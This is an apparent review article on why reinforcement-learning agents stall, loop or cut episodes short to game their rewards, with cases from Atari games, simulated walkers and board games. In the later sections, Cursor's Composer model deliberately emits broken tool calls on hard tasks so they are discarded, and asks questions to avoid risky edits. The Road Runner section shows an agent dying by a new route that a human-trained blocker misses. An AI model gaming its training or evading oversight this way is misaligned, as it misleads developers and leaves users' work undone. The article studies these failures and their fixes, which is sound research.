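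For Humanoid, a simulated human figure, the bonus is 5 per step. Standing still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright, and falling forward at the end brings the total above 5,000. A figure that tries to walk and falls after 100 steps gives up 4,500 points of bonus. Learning to walk involves many early falls, so the bonus discourages the attempts the agent needs to make.

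A Humanoid that walks well earns more than one that stands still, because it collects the same bonus plus extra for its speed. The researchers describe standing still as a likely local optimum, meaning that any small change to the policy makes it worse, even though a very different policy would be better. They set 6,000 as their threshold for success. Earlier work had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280, which they consider meaningless as measures of walking. An agent could pass the lower one by standing upright for a little over 500 steps.

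Mania and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting the bonus during training and restoring it for the final evaluation. Removing the bonus during training doesn't always work, however. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step on another simulated walker, with a different learning algorithm, and tested every resulting policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With a bonus of 5, the agent tended to stand still. With no bonus, it tended to fall forward because a basic walking gait was too hard to discover. Mania and colleagues suspect that designers added the bonus to help policies that choose their actions partly at random. The randomness keeps the robot moving, so these policies are less likely to get stuck standing still.

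*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) reports similar behaviour in Hopper. An agent trained with γ = 1 and no information about the remaining time actively kept itself in place and collected the bonus for staying alive. When the researchers added the remaining time to the agent's inputs, it learned to hop forward, so the missing information was probably part of the cause. The lack of discounting alone doesn't make standing still the better choice, because a robot that hops forward without falling collects the same bonus.

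### Refusing to serve in Tennis

Atari games offer a case closer to Murphy's. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a toolkit that turns Atari games into reinforcement-learning tasks, with an option to end an episode after a fixed number of frames. The paper justifies this option with the game Tennis, where an agent could otherwise play forever by refusing to serve. At that point, the designers were only guarding against a possibility.

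Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) report in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that random actions in Tennis and Pitfall! bring far more negative reward than positive. Agents therefore learn to do nothing, which in Tennis means not serving.

An agent that wins one point in ten loses a net 0.8 points on average for every point played, while an agent that never serves loses nothing. Refusing to serve is therefore the better policy at that skill level, with or without discounting. An agent that won most of its points would do better to serve, but an agent that has stopped serving gets little of the practice it needs to reach that level. Unlike Murphy's program, which could no longer prevent its loss, these agents might have learned to win.

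Not every weak agent stalls. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado and colleagues (2017) report an agent whose average score in Tennis stayed between −23.8 and −23.9 from 10 million to 200 million frames of training. The worst possible score is −24, so this agent kept playing and lost almost every point. An agent that refused to serve would have scored much closer to zero.

Toromanoff and colleagues point out that agents learn to do nothing even when episodes have a time limit, and that time limits distort scores in other games, where good agents play until time runs out. They recommend ending an episode only after five minutes without reward, with no other limit in practice. This saves computing time on an agent that never serves, but it doesn't give the agent an incentive to serve. The rule also handles an emulator bug that leaves some games stuck for ever. In BattleZone,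 more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game, so an endless episode is not by itself evidence that an agent is stalling.

Better exploration can stop agents from stalling. *Never Give Up* (Pritzel, Bolt and Blundell, 2020) gave an agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which makes standing still less attractive. The agent was the first to score above zero in Pitfall! without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features, with a mean of 8,400.

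### Dawdling in won positions

An agent can also prolong an episode without having any reason to. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is rewarded only for the result, so a win in 30 moves is worth as much as a win in 90. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) notes that once victory is assured, such an agent often makes moves that people see as clearly inferior.

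*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) gives an example from a chess variant in which stalemate counts as a win. White is clearly winning and has a strong, tempting rook check. AlphaZero plays a different move, and the commentary explains that the program is optimised only for the end result. The game still ends in checkmate.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) measured stalling in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The agent was of the AlphaZero type and received a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, with no discounting. In one position, it could win at once or make another move that guaranteed a win on its next turn. In most of 100 runs of its search, it preferred the slower move. In a second position, where nearly every move had an estimated value above 0.98, the agent played the game out 100 times and took more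 moves than necessary in 49 of them.

The figure of 49 suggests that the agent was indifferent to delay. An agent that wanted to prolong the game would have delayed nearly every time, since delaying carried no risk, and one that wanted to finish quickly would almost never have delayed. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per move, a win two moves later would have been worth about 2 percent less, which might have been enough to make the agent choose the earlier win.

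*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* reports that slack moves occasionally lose an advantage and change the result. In chess they also risk a draw, because a player can claim one after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, checked Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, against databases of perfect play in simple endings. With a strong network and a modest amount of search, it made only 714 mistakes in about 20.6 million positions with four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the outcome under perfect play, however much it delayed checkmate. They leave open how often a winning program that delays checkmate would run into the fifty-move rule.

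Users had noticed that Leela Chess Zero was slow to finish games it was winning. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), a thread on the project's mailing list, one participant replied that the engine's endgame results were quite good but the aesthetics were not. The developers added the moves-left head, an additional output of the neural network that predicts how much longer the game will last. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) lists intended uses for this output, including steering the search towards shorter wins and reducing "shuffling", or moving pieces back and forth without progress. The developers also hoped to use it in the training games so that the network would learn to avoid shuffling by itself.

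According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the prediction has no effect until the program evaluates a position as above 0.80 or below −0.80, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The search then adds a bonus for moves that shorten a win. The bonus is at most 0.03 by default, so it can decide between moves that are about equally good but can't make the program give up much of its chance of winning to win faster.

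Discounting would also favour quick wins, but it has no such limit. At γ = 0.99 per move, a certain win in 60 moves is worth about 0.55. A gamble with a 70 percent chance of winning in 20 moves, and a draw otherwise, is worth about 0.57, so the agent would take it.

When Leela is losing, the same setting gives the bonus to moves that make the game longer. The developers deliberately gave the program this preference for delay because a human opponent may still make a mistake.

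## Why do agents loop instead of finishing?

The program that paused Tetris was avoiding a loss. Other agents prolong an episode because they keep getting reward, usually by repeating a short loop of actions that earns a little each time.

### The boat race in CoastRunners

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

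The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, arriving just as they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track. The agent still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than an agent could score by completing the course normally. Looping earns more points the longer an episode runs, so the margin depends on episode length, which the post doesn't give.

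OpenAI suggests having agents learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to finish the race, or from people's ratings of whole episodes. A very small amount of such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. It also suggests training agents on many similar games so that they infer a "common sense" reward, though they could infer the wrong one.

### When a loop beats the finish

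Suppose that finishing a race takes 200 steps, earns 100 points and ends the episode, while a loop takes 40 steps and earns 10. Rewards are not discounted. Finishing earns 0.5 points per step and looping only 0.25, but the agent can finish only once. Ten loops take 400 steps and also earn 100 points, so looping earns more once the agent completes an eleventh. Which behaviour earns more therefore depends on the time limit.

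An agent that can see the clock has a third option, which is to loop until 200 steps remain and then finish.

| Time limit in steps | Finish at once | Loop until time runs out | Loop, then finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 250 | 300 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

Looping and then finishing is always worth 50 points more than looping alone, because the last 200 steps earn 100 points instead of 50. But a policy that responds only to the current screen, with no clock or memory, can't tell when to switch from looping to finishing, so it is roughly limited to the first two behaviours.

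If there is no time limit, looping has a higher return than finishing at every discount factor, partly because the first loop gives a reward after 40 steps and the race only after 200. At γ = 0.99, the prize for finishing is worth about 13 at the start and endless looping about 20, so the designer would have to raise the prize above 151 to make finishing better.

### Endless bonuses in Atari games

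Toromanoff and colleagues found loops like this in five Atari games. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level. The agent learned to take the same bonus over and over until the game timed out, and never reached a good score. Agents behaved very similarly in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

The researchers describe these loops as suboptimal. The agent finds one quickly and repeats it for the rest of training, although better play would score more. In CoastRunners, by contrast, looping scored more than finishing the race. Poor exploration may partly explain the Atari loops. In Kangaroo, for example, the agent learned to collect easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next one.

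Another likely cause is *reward clipping*, a common practice in which the training algorithm limits every reward to between −1 and 1. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row lead to a single reward of 300, which the algorithm counts as 1. The agent therefore learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. In the race example, clipping would reduce both the prize of 100 and the 10 points for each loop to 1. In the time the race takes, the agent could complete five loops. These would score only 50 points in the game, but after clipping they would earn a reward of 5, compared with 1 for finishing.

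Agents also miss chances to prolong a game. In Riverraid, shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while collecting it lets the player keep playing longer. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents don't recognise the fuel as a potential bonus and die quickly.

### What a time cap does to the score

Researchers usually stopped Atari games after 5 or 30 minutes, and Toromanoff and colleagues argue that these caps make scores hard to compare. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, the agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5. Several leading agents had almost identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all played until time ran out. People set the high scores over several hours of play, and Toromanoff and colleagues argue that a 30-minute limit would have put those scores out of reach.

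Their protocol, SABER, removes the cap in both training and testing, apart from a practical limit of 100 hours and the five-minute limit on play without reward. They measured scores on a scale where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is the human world record. Their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, had these results with different caps:

| Cap on playing time | Median score | Games above the world record |
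|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.81% | 1 |
| None | 3.13% | 4 |

In Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, the agent was still playing and scoring after 100 hours. The median barely changed, so the cap mattered a lot in a few games and very little in most.

SABER doesn't stop an agent from looping for reward. Each bonus in Bank Heist restarts the five-minute clock, so an agent that collects one often enough can continue for 100 hours. The longer limit probably changes reported scores much more than it changes what agents learn. Thirty minutes of play already contains about 27,000 decisions at the usual rate of one every four frames, and with a typical discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 decisions away has almost no weight.

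### A loop and a bug in Q*bert

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used an evolution strategy that had no discounting and selected networks only by their total score in a game. The algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, played one game with each, and averaged the 50 highest-scoring copies to form the next network. Each game could last up to 25,000 steps and included all the player's lives, so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives.

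In Q\*bert, players jump between platforms while enemies chase them. One agent gathered some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, and the agent repeated this over and over.

Another agent completed the first level and then jumped around, seemingly at random. The game didn't advance to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points within the step limit. The researchers don't know why this happens. The agent couldn't trigger the bug reliably, and 22 of 30 test games with the same network ended with a low score. Hardly any of its games scored near its mean of 263,242.

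A programmer could remove the second exploit by fixing the software. The first would still work in a bug-free version of the game, because it uses only the ordinary rules for points and extra lives. To remove it, a designer would have to change the scoring or the definition of an episode. Toromanoff and colleagues note that several well-known Atari agents were trained on episodes that ended when the agent lost its first life. Under that rule, jumping off the platform would end the episode, probably before the agent received any points for the enemy.

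### The bicycle that rode in circles

Designers can also create a loop by accident when they add rewards to help an agent learn. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that starts with random movements would almost never reach a distant goal, so they added a reward for riding towards it. Giving extra rewards for intermediate progress is called *reward shaping*.

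The first bicycle experiments didn't penalise the agent for riding away from the goal, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. On a circle with a 20-metre radius, far from the goal, the bicycle gets about 40 metres closer during one half of each lap and 40 metres farther away during the other. The agent is rewarded for approaching on every lap and never penalised for moving away again. *ELLA* (2021) retells the story with the bicycle circling the goal, but the agent would get no reward for riding a circle centred on the goal, because it would never get any closer.

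Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds 3 points for every move forward between positions. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns a net 1 point. Without a time limit, the agent can repeat this forever.

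### Why potential-based shaping pays nothing for a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such rewards without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) compares potentials to heights on a landscape. Without discounting, the agent gains reward for climbing and loses exactly as much on the way down. For a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the extra rewards add up to

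[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

In a loop of any length, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add 3 points for a step forward, but they also subtract 3 for a step back. Going forward and back then loses the agent 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

With discounting, the same cancellation leaves a remainder. A loop of n steps that starts and ends in s brings an extra discounted reward of

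γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s)

Under potential-based reward shaping, an agent that stays where it is loses reward at each step if the potential is positive and gains reward if it is negative. Suppose the designer sets the potential to minus the distance from the goal. At a distance of 10, with γ = 0.99, an agent that stays still receives an extra 0.1 per step. This gives it no advantage, because over an endless episode the discounted extra reward totals 10 on every route from that place, including staying still, as long as the potentials are bounded.

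More generally, the shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The ranking of the actions doesn't change, so neither does the best policy. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other kind of change can make a bad policy optimal in some task. They trace several well-known "bugs" in earlier reward shaping to rewards without this form.

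In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) also interpret CoastRunners as a case where a shaping reward for hitting targets changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. This describes the gap between the score and the intended goal well, but in OpenAI's account, the researchers used the game's own score rather than adding the targets to an existing reward for finishing. Replacing the target points with differences in potential would have made circling worthless, but the designers would still have had to add a reward for finishing.

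### Potentials at the end of an episode

The guarantee needs one more condition when episodes can end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an episode that starts in state s₀ and ends after N steps in state s_N. All the potentials in between cancel, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions help determine the state in which the episode ends, so they affect Φ(s_N) but not Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts.

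Grześ gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should take the second. But from a state with a potential of zero, shaping makes the first exit worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the first has the higher shaped return whenever γ is above about 0.1.

The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but nothing follows the last step, so the agent would keep whatever that step added. Grześ had earlier suggested making only the final shaping reward zero, but that fails because the agent could still benefit from a high potential in the state just before the end.

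The rule also applies when a step limit ends the episode, if the algorithm counts nothing after the cutoff. Otherwise the agent would have an incentive to be in a high-potential state when time runs out, even if it couldn't reach the goal from there. A state needs zero potential only when an episode ends there, so it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. If the algorithm learns the potentials, it won't necessarily learn zero potentials for the final states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that designers must impose the condition explicitly in that case.

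When only reaching the goal is rewarded, this correction gives every attempt that misses the goal the same total return, whether the agent came close or wandered off at the start. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves the final potentials as they are to speed up learning, even though this may change the best policy.

### Progress rewards and other remedies

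*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that carry out long tasks with images and tools. A program checks what share of a task's subgoals the agent has completed with valid evidence. The agent's reward at each step is the change in that share, minus a penalty for errors. If a subgoal loses its evidence and later regains it, the two changes cancel. The share doesn't return to zero at the end, because here it is the objective itself, and it reaches 100 percent only when the agent has completed the whole task.

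They compared this with a reward that gives the full current share at every step, so a completed subgoal keeps earning reward until the episode ends. On 500 test tasks, the agent rewarded for changes in the share completed 25.8 percent and the agent rewarded for the full share completed 22.6 percent. An agent with no progress reward completed 23.8 percent, so rewarding the full share may have been worse than giving no progress reward. The researchers suggest that it rewards the agent again for progress it has already made. But they measured completed tasks, not how often the agents repeated themselves, so the result is only indirect evidence of looping.

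A simpler remedy is to give each bonus only once per episode. *ELLA*, which trains agents to follow complex instructions, does this with its bonuses for completing relevant simpler instructions, and cites the bicycle example as the reason. In successful episodes it also subtracts the bonuses at the final step, so an agent gains nothing by collecting them on the way to the goal.

Other designers penalise repetition directly. *PokeRL* (2026) trains an agent to play Pokémon Red, with a small penalty when it visits a position more than three times and a larger one after five visits. The system also detects repetitive patterns in the last 20 actions, penalises them and gives a small bonus when the agent breaks out of one. If that bonus exceeded the penalties, the agent could loop by repeatedly falling into patterns to earn the bonus for leaving them. Penalties for revisiting a position also discourage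 useful returns, such as walking back through a corridor.

An agent may learn to loop even when looping brings no net gain in reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used a gridworld where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent also had three simulated needs. It lost reward as they grew over time and received extra reward for relieving them. One need was to pick things up, so the agent could drop the key and pick it up again for another reward.

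When the needs grew quickly, nine trained agents learned to loop and almost never reached the goal. In 200 layouts of the grid, their mean discounted return was −0.94, and the best of their 1,749 unsuccessful episodes returned −0.54. In every layout, Metoyer found a way to reach the goal with a return of at least 0.97. The agents earned some reward each time they picked up the key, but lost more as their other two needs grew. Metoyer made this comparison after the experiments, and in a second gridworld the looping was only temporary. Even so, looping lowered these agents' own return, so looping alone doesn't show that an agent has found the best way to get reward.

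## Why do agents end episodes early or make them not count?

A looping agent prolongs an episode to collect more reward. An agent that expects a penalty may do better to end the episode before the penalty arrives, or to spoil the attempt so that the developers leave it out of training. An episode that ends early still counts, with whatever reward the agent had collected by then, while a *discarded episode* brings neither reward nor penalty.

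Suppose an agent can still collect 5 points but then has an even chance of losing 30. Continuing is worth −10 on average, so the agent does better by ending the episode, which is worth 0. Kobayashi's hanging robot learned to fail as fast as possible because every step had a negative reward, but the risk of one large penalty later can have the same effect. Some coding models have similarly made programs exit before the tests could fail.

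### Dying to replay a level in Road Runner

People often cite an agent playing the Atari game Road Runner as an example of quitting to avoid a loss. The player controls a bird chased by the Coyote, earns points for eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out, and loses a life if the two touch. The blog post *How AI Agents Cheat* quotes a list of such cases, according to which the agent kills itself at the end of the first level "to avoid losing in level 2". In other accounts, the agent dies so that it can play the first level again.

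*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports that a game-playing agent learns to die at a precise time so that it repeats part of Level 1. It earns more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Dying doesn't end the game, because the agent continues with its next life, so this agent is more like the Q\*bert agent that traded lives for points than one that quits.

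An agent can score more by deliberately dying near the end of Level 1 if replaying the last part of that level earns more points than using the same life on Level 2. As a simplified example, suppose the agent reaches the end of Level 1 with one spare life, the replay earns 2,000 points, and the agent earns 500 points on Level 2 before it loses a life there. Playing on earns 1,000 points across its two lives, while dying first earns 2,500 (2,000 from the replay and 500 on Level 2).

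| Choice at the end of Level 1 | Return if the episode is the whole game | Return if a lost life ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Play on into Level 2 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Die and replay | 2,500 | 0 |

Dying gives the agent a higher total score as long as it earns less than 2,000 points per life on Level 2. A player who could earn 5,000 would get 10,000 by playing on and only 7,000 by dying first. Saunders and colleagues therefore call the behaviour a local optimum that a human player would never get stuck in.

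*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) lists Road Runner among eight Atari games with a "score exploit", where agents using simple exploration find a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. The list also includes Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham, where Toromanoff and colleagues found agents looping for bonuses.

### Trying to stop the agent from dying

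Saunders and colleagues tested whether human oversight could keep an agent from ever making a serious mistake. They counted any death on Level 1 of the game as a catastrophe. A person watched the agent play for about four and a half hours and blocked each action that was about to cause one. The team then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking.

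In an early version, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they were almost as common as for an agent without oversight. The Blocker still prevented the usual way of dying, but the agent had found another way, which was to move along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker presumably failed because this position looked unlike its training examples.

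The agent's reward helps distinguish this exploit from clumsy play. Deaths had also risen briefly a few times earlier in training, but then the agent's reward fell, so Saunders and colleagues don't count those episodes as the exploit. They spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data, then retrained it, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005.

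The researchers also tried penalizing deaths instead of blocking them. The penalty exceeded the best score of an unsupervised agent by 15,000, so no replay could make up for a death. Deaths became much rarer but didn't seem to be falling towards zero, and at random times the agent got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly. In Pong, the researchers traced a similar problem to forgetting, because the agent had to repeat the mistake now and then to relearn how bad it was. An agent can therefore keep ending its lives early even when the penalty outweighs anything it could gain.

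### When a lost life ends the episode

The replay in Road Runner increases the agent's reward only if the training algorithm counts points scored after the death. Those points don't count under the rule mentioned for Q\*bert, which ends the training episode when a life is lost. DQN, a system that reached human-level scores in many Atari games in 2015, introduced this rule.

The game continues with the agent's next life, but DQN counts everything after the death as zero, as it would at any other ending. In the example above, this lowers the value of dying from 2,500 to 0 and the value of playing on from 1,000 to 500, so the agent should go on to Level 2. Saunders and colleagues list the rule among the settings for their Space Invaders agent but not for their Road Runner agent, which is consistent with the Road Runner agent finding the exploit.

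Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, explain that ending an episode when the agent loses a life in effect teaches it to avoid losing a life at all costs, because almost all Atari games give positive rewards. They find it difficult to imagine a situation where losing a life would be the best policy. Road Runner comes close to being one, at least for an agent that plays Level 2 badly. If rewards were negative, the same rule would encourage the agent to die.

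The rule often helps. Roderick and colleagues trained agents with and without it on two games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, the agent with the rule improved much faster. The agent without it caught up about halfway through training, though its scores varied more. In Seaquest, a more complex game with longer episodes, the agent with the rule did significantly better throughout.

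But the rule also hides how one life affects the next. In Breakout, the bricks an agent destroys in one life are still gone in the next, so the starting state of each new "episode" depends on the agent's earlier play. An agent that learns from each life separately has no incentive to leave its next life in a good position. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for such experiments, turns the rule off by default and notes that the rule keeps the agent from learning the true consequences of losing a life.

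Ending the episode when the player loses a life seems to matter a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must explore many rooms. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* reports that the same exploring agent scored an average of 1,127 without this rule and 142.5 with it, in a version of the game with some randomness, but calls the evidence anecdotal. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) dropped the rule because its agent learned partly from an expert who had kept playing after losing a life, and notes that the rule makes agents risk-averse. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because the number of lives is game-specific information.

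### Composer's broken tool calls

The Road Runner agent changed what happened next in the game, whereas a coding model called Composer learned to keep its likely failures out of the training data.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on live use. Cursor deploys a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests the result. It can release a new version about every five hours.

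Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Originally, Cursor discarded training examples with broken tool calls. Composer then learned to produce a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by including broken tool calls in training as negative examples.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" this trick and used it deliberately, but AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026), a commentary on the incident, says the model didn't know it was gaming the system. Neither offers evidence about what the model represented. Cursor doesn't say how often the broken calls occurred or how much more common they were on hard tasks.

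That last figure would be useful because malformed calls can multiply for reasons other than avoiding hard questions. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains models to do research with tools, at first returned an error message after a malformed call and let the model continue. After about 40 training steps, smaller models often collapsed into producing large numbers of malformed calls, which crashed the training. The researchers solved this by ending the attempt immediately and treating it as a format violation. They describe the problem as instability and don't suggest that the models were avoiding hard questions.

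Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want their work done and won't accept a trick. This is plausible as long as users' reactions reach the training algorithm. When Cursor discarded the examples with broken calls, it also discarded any sign that users were unhappy with them.

### How a discarded action can spread

A broken call can become more common even if it never earns a reward, because the probabilities of all available actions must add up to 1. If training makes one action less likely, the others become more likely.

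Suppose a model can either attempt a task or make a broken call, which the developers always discard. An attempt earns +1 if it succeeds, with probability 0.2, and −1 if it fails, so its average reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

A *softmax* policy keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. With a score of u for attempting and w for the broken call, the probability of an attempt is

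q = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eʷ)

A policy-gradient algorithm compares each reward R with a reference level B, called the *baseline*. If the reward is above the baseline, the algorithm raises the score of the action that earned it. After an attempt, it makes these changes, where α is a small step size:

- u changes by α(R − B)(1 − q)
- w changes by −α(R − B)(1 − q)

After a broken call, nothing changes. Since the model makes an attempt with probability q, the average change in u is

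αq(1 − q)(−0.6 − B)

With a baseline of 0, the score for attempting falls on average and the score for the broken call rises by the same amount. If the model starts with a 90 percent chance of attempting the task and α is 0.1, the average update lowers that chance to 50 percent after about 110 tries and to 10 percent after about 220. The decline then slows because the model updates only after attempts, and it makes fewer attempts.

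On an easy task with a success probability of 0.9, the average reward is +0.8 and attempts become more likely. The two effects balance at a success probability of ½. A model that can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones will therefore learn to break its calls mainly on the hard ones, as Cursor describes. It can learn this without any information that broken calls are discarded, or even that it is in training.

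Real models choose among many possible responses, and penalizing a failed attempt makes all the alternatives a little more likely. Most of these are other ways of attempting the task, and if they fail too, they are penalized and become less likely again. A response that the developers discard never gets such a penalty.

### Why the baseline matters

Many algorithms for training language models have the model try the same task several times and use the group's average reward as the baseline. In the example, this average is −0.6 if it covers only the attempts that the developers keep. A success is then 1.6 above the baseline and a failure is 0.4 below it. There are four failures for every success, so these cancel out, and training does not, on average, push the model towards the broken call.

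If the algorithm computes the baseline from the same attempts it learns from, the changes cancel exactly in every group. But nothing reduces the number of broken calls either, so a model that already makes many of them has no incentive to stop.

The baseline has to be the average reward for the same task. Suppose half the tasks are hard, as above, and half are easy, with an average reward of +0.8. The average across both is 0.1. With that as the baseline, a typical attempt at a hard task falls 0.7 below it, and the model abandons hard tasks faster than it would with a baseline of 0. As more of the remaining attempts are at easy tasks, the baseline rises towards 0.8, which puts each hard attempt even further below it. The average reward that developers see would also rise from 0.1 to 0.8 without the model getting any better at its work.

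Normally, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the average update at all. If the developers keep the broken calls and give them −1, the baseline appears in the update for both actions and drops out:

αq(1 − q)[(−0.6 − B) − (−1 − B)] = 0.4αq(1 − q)

Attempts then become more likely whatever the baseline. Discarding one of the actions removes its half of the calculation, so the baseline affects whether attempts become more likely.

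Another option is to leave invalid attempts out of the policy update but count them in the group average, as *SynPlanResearch-R1* does for attempts it classes as void. If half the responses in the example are broken calls and each counts as −1, the group average is −0.8, so real attempts are above average and become more likely. If the broken calls counted as 0, the average would be −0.3, and real attempts would still become less likely.

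The table compares these options for the hard task. A positive number means that attempts become more likely.

| Treatment of broken calls | Baseline | Average push towards attempting, divided by αq(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 0 | −0.6 |
| Discarded | Average of kept attempts at the same task | 0 |
| Discarded | Average over easy and hard tasks | −0.7 |
| Left out of the update, counted as −1 in the group average | −0.8 | +0.2 |
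| Kept, with a reward of −1 | Any | +0.4 |

Jackson and colleagues don't say which baseline Cursor used in live training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging over a group of attempts at each task, but for training in simulated coding environments. In live use, a person normally sends a request once and gets one response, so a group average for the same task would be hard to obtain. A baseline shared across many different requests, or no baseline, would explain why the broken calls spread. This is only an inference, and Cursor could instead have used a network that estimates the expected reward for each request.

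Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test whether a behaviour like Composer's spreads because of how training treats discarded examples or for some other reason.

### When to discard an attempt

Developers have good reasons to discard some attempts. *iCoder-27B* (2026), on training a model to write industrial code, gives the example of a testing system that breaks down before it evaluates the model's answer, because of missing files or mismatched software. Scoring these attempts as −1 would penalize the model for failures it did not cause, so the developers leave them out of the update.

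Composer's case is different because a model can produce an invalid tool call at any time. Discarding attempts is safe only if the model can't influence which ones are discarded. This may be hard to ensure, because a program the model writes might also crash the testing system.

The size of the penalty matters too. If a failed attempt earns −1 and a broken call only −0.5, the broken call is still better when the chance of success is below 25 percent. With the 20 percent chance in the example, the model would keep breaking its calls. Cursor doesn't say how large a penalty it chose.

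*The Cost of Failure* (2026) describes a method that rewards valid tool calls by giving each attempt a separate score for whether its calls worked and comparing that score with those of other attempts at the same task. When every attempt in a group fails, the outcome rewards all equal the baseline, so the model can't learn from them, but it can still learn from the tool-call scores. With a success probability of 0.2 and eight attempts per group, every attempt fails about 17 percent of the time.

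### Clarifying questions instead of risky edits

Composer also found a way to avoid penalties without producing invalid output. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to users' code. Jackson and colleagues report that it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wouldn't be punished for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward function to stabilise its behaviour.

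These examples stayed in the training data, but the part of the reward that could be negative did not apply to responses without an edit. Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. Editing then has a higher expected reward than asking only if the chance of a good edit is above 50 percent. If a good edit earned only +0.1, that chance would need to be above 91 percent.

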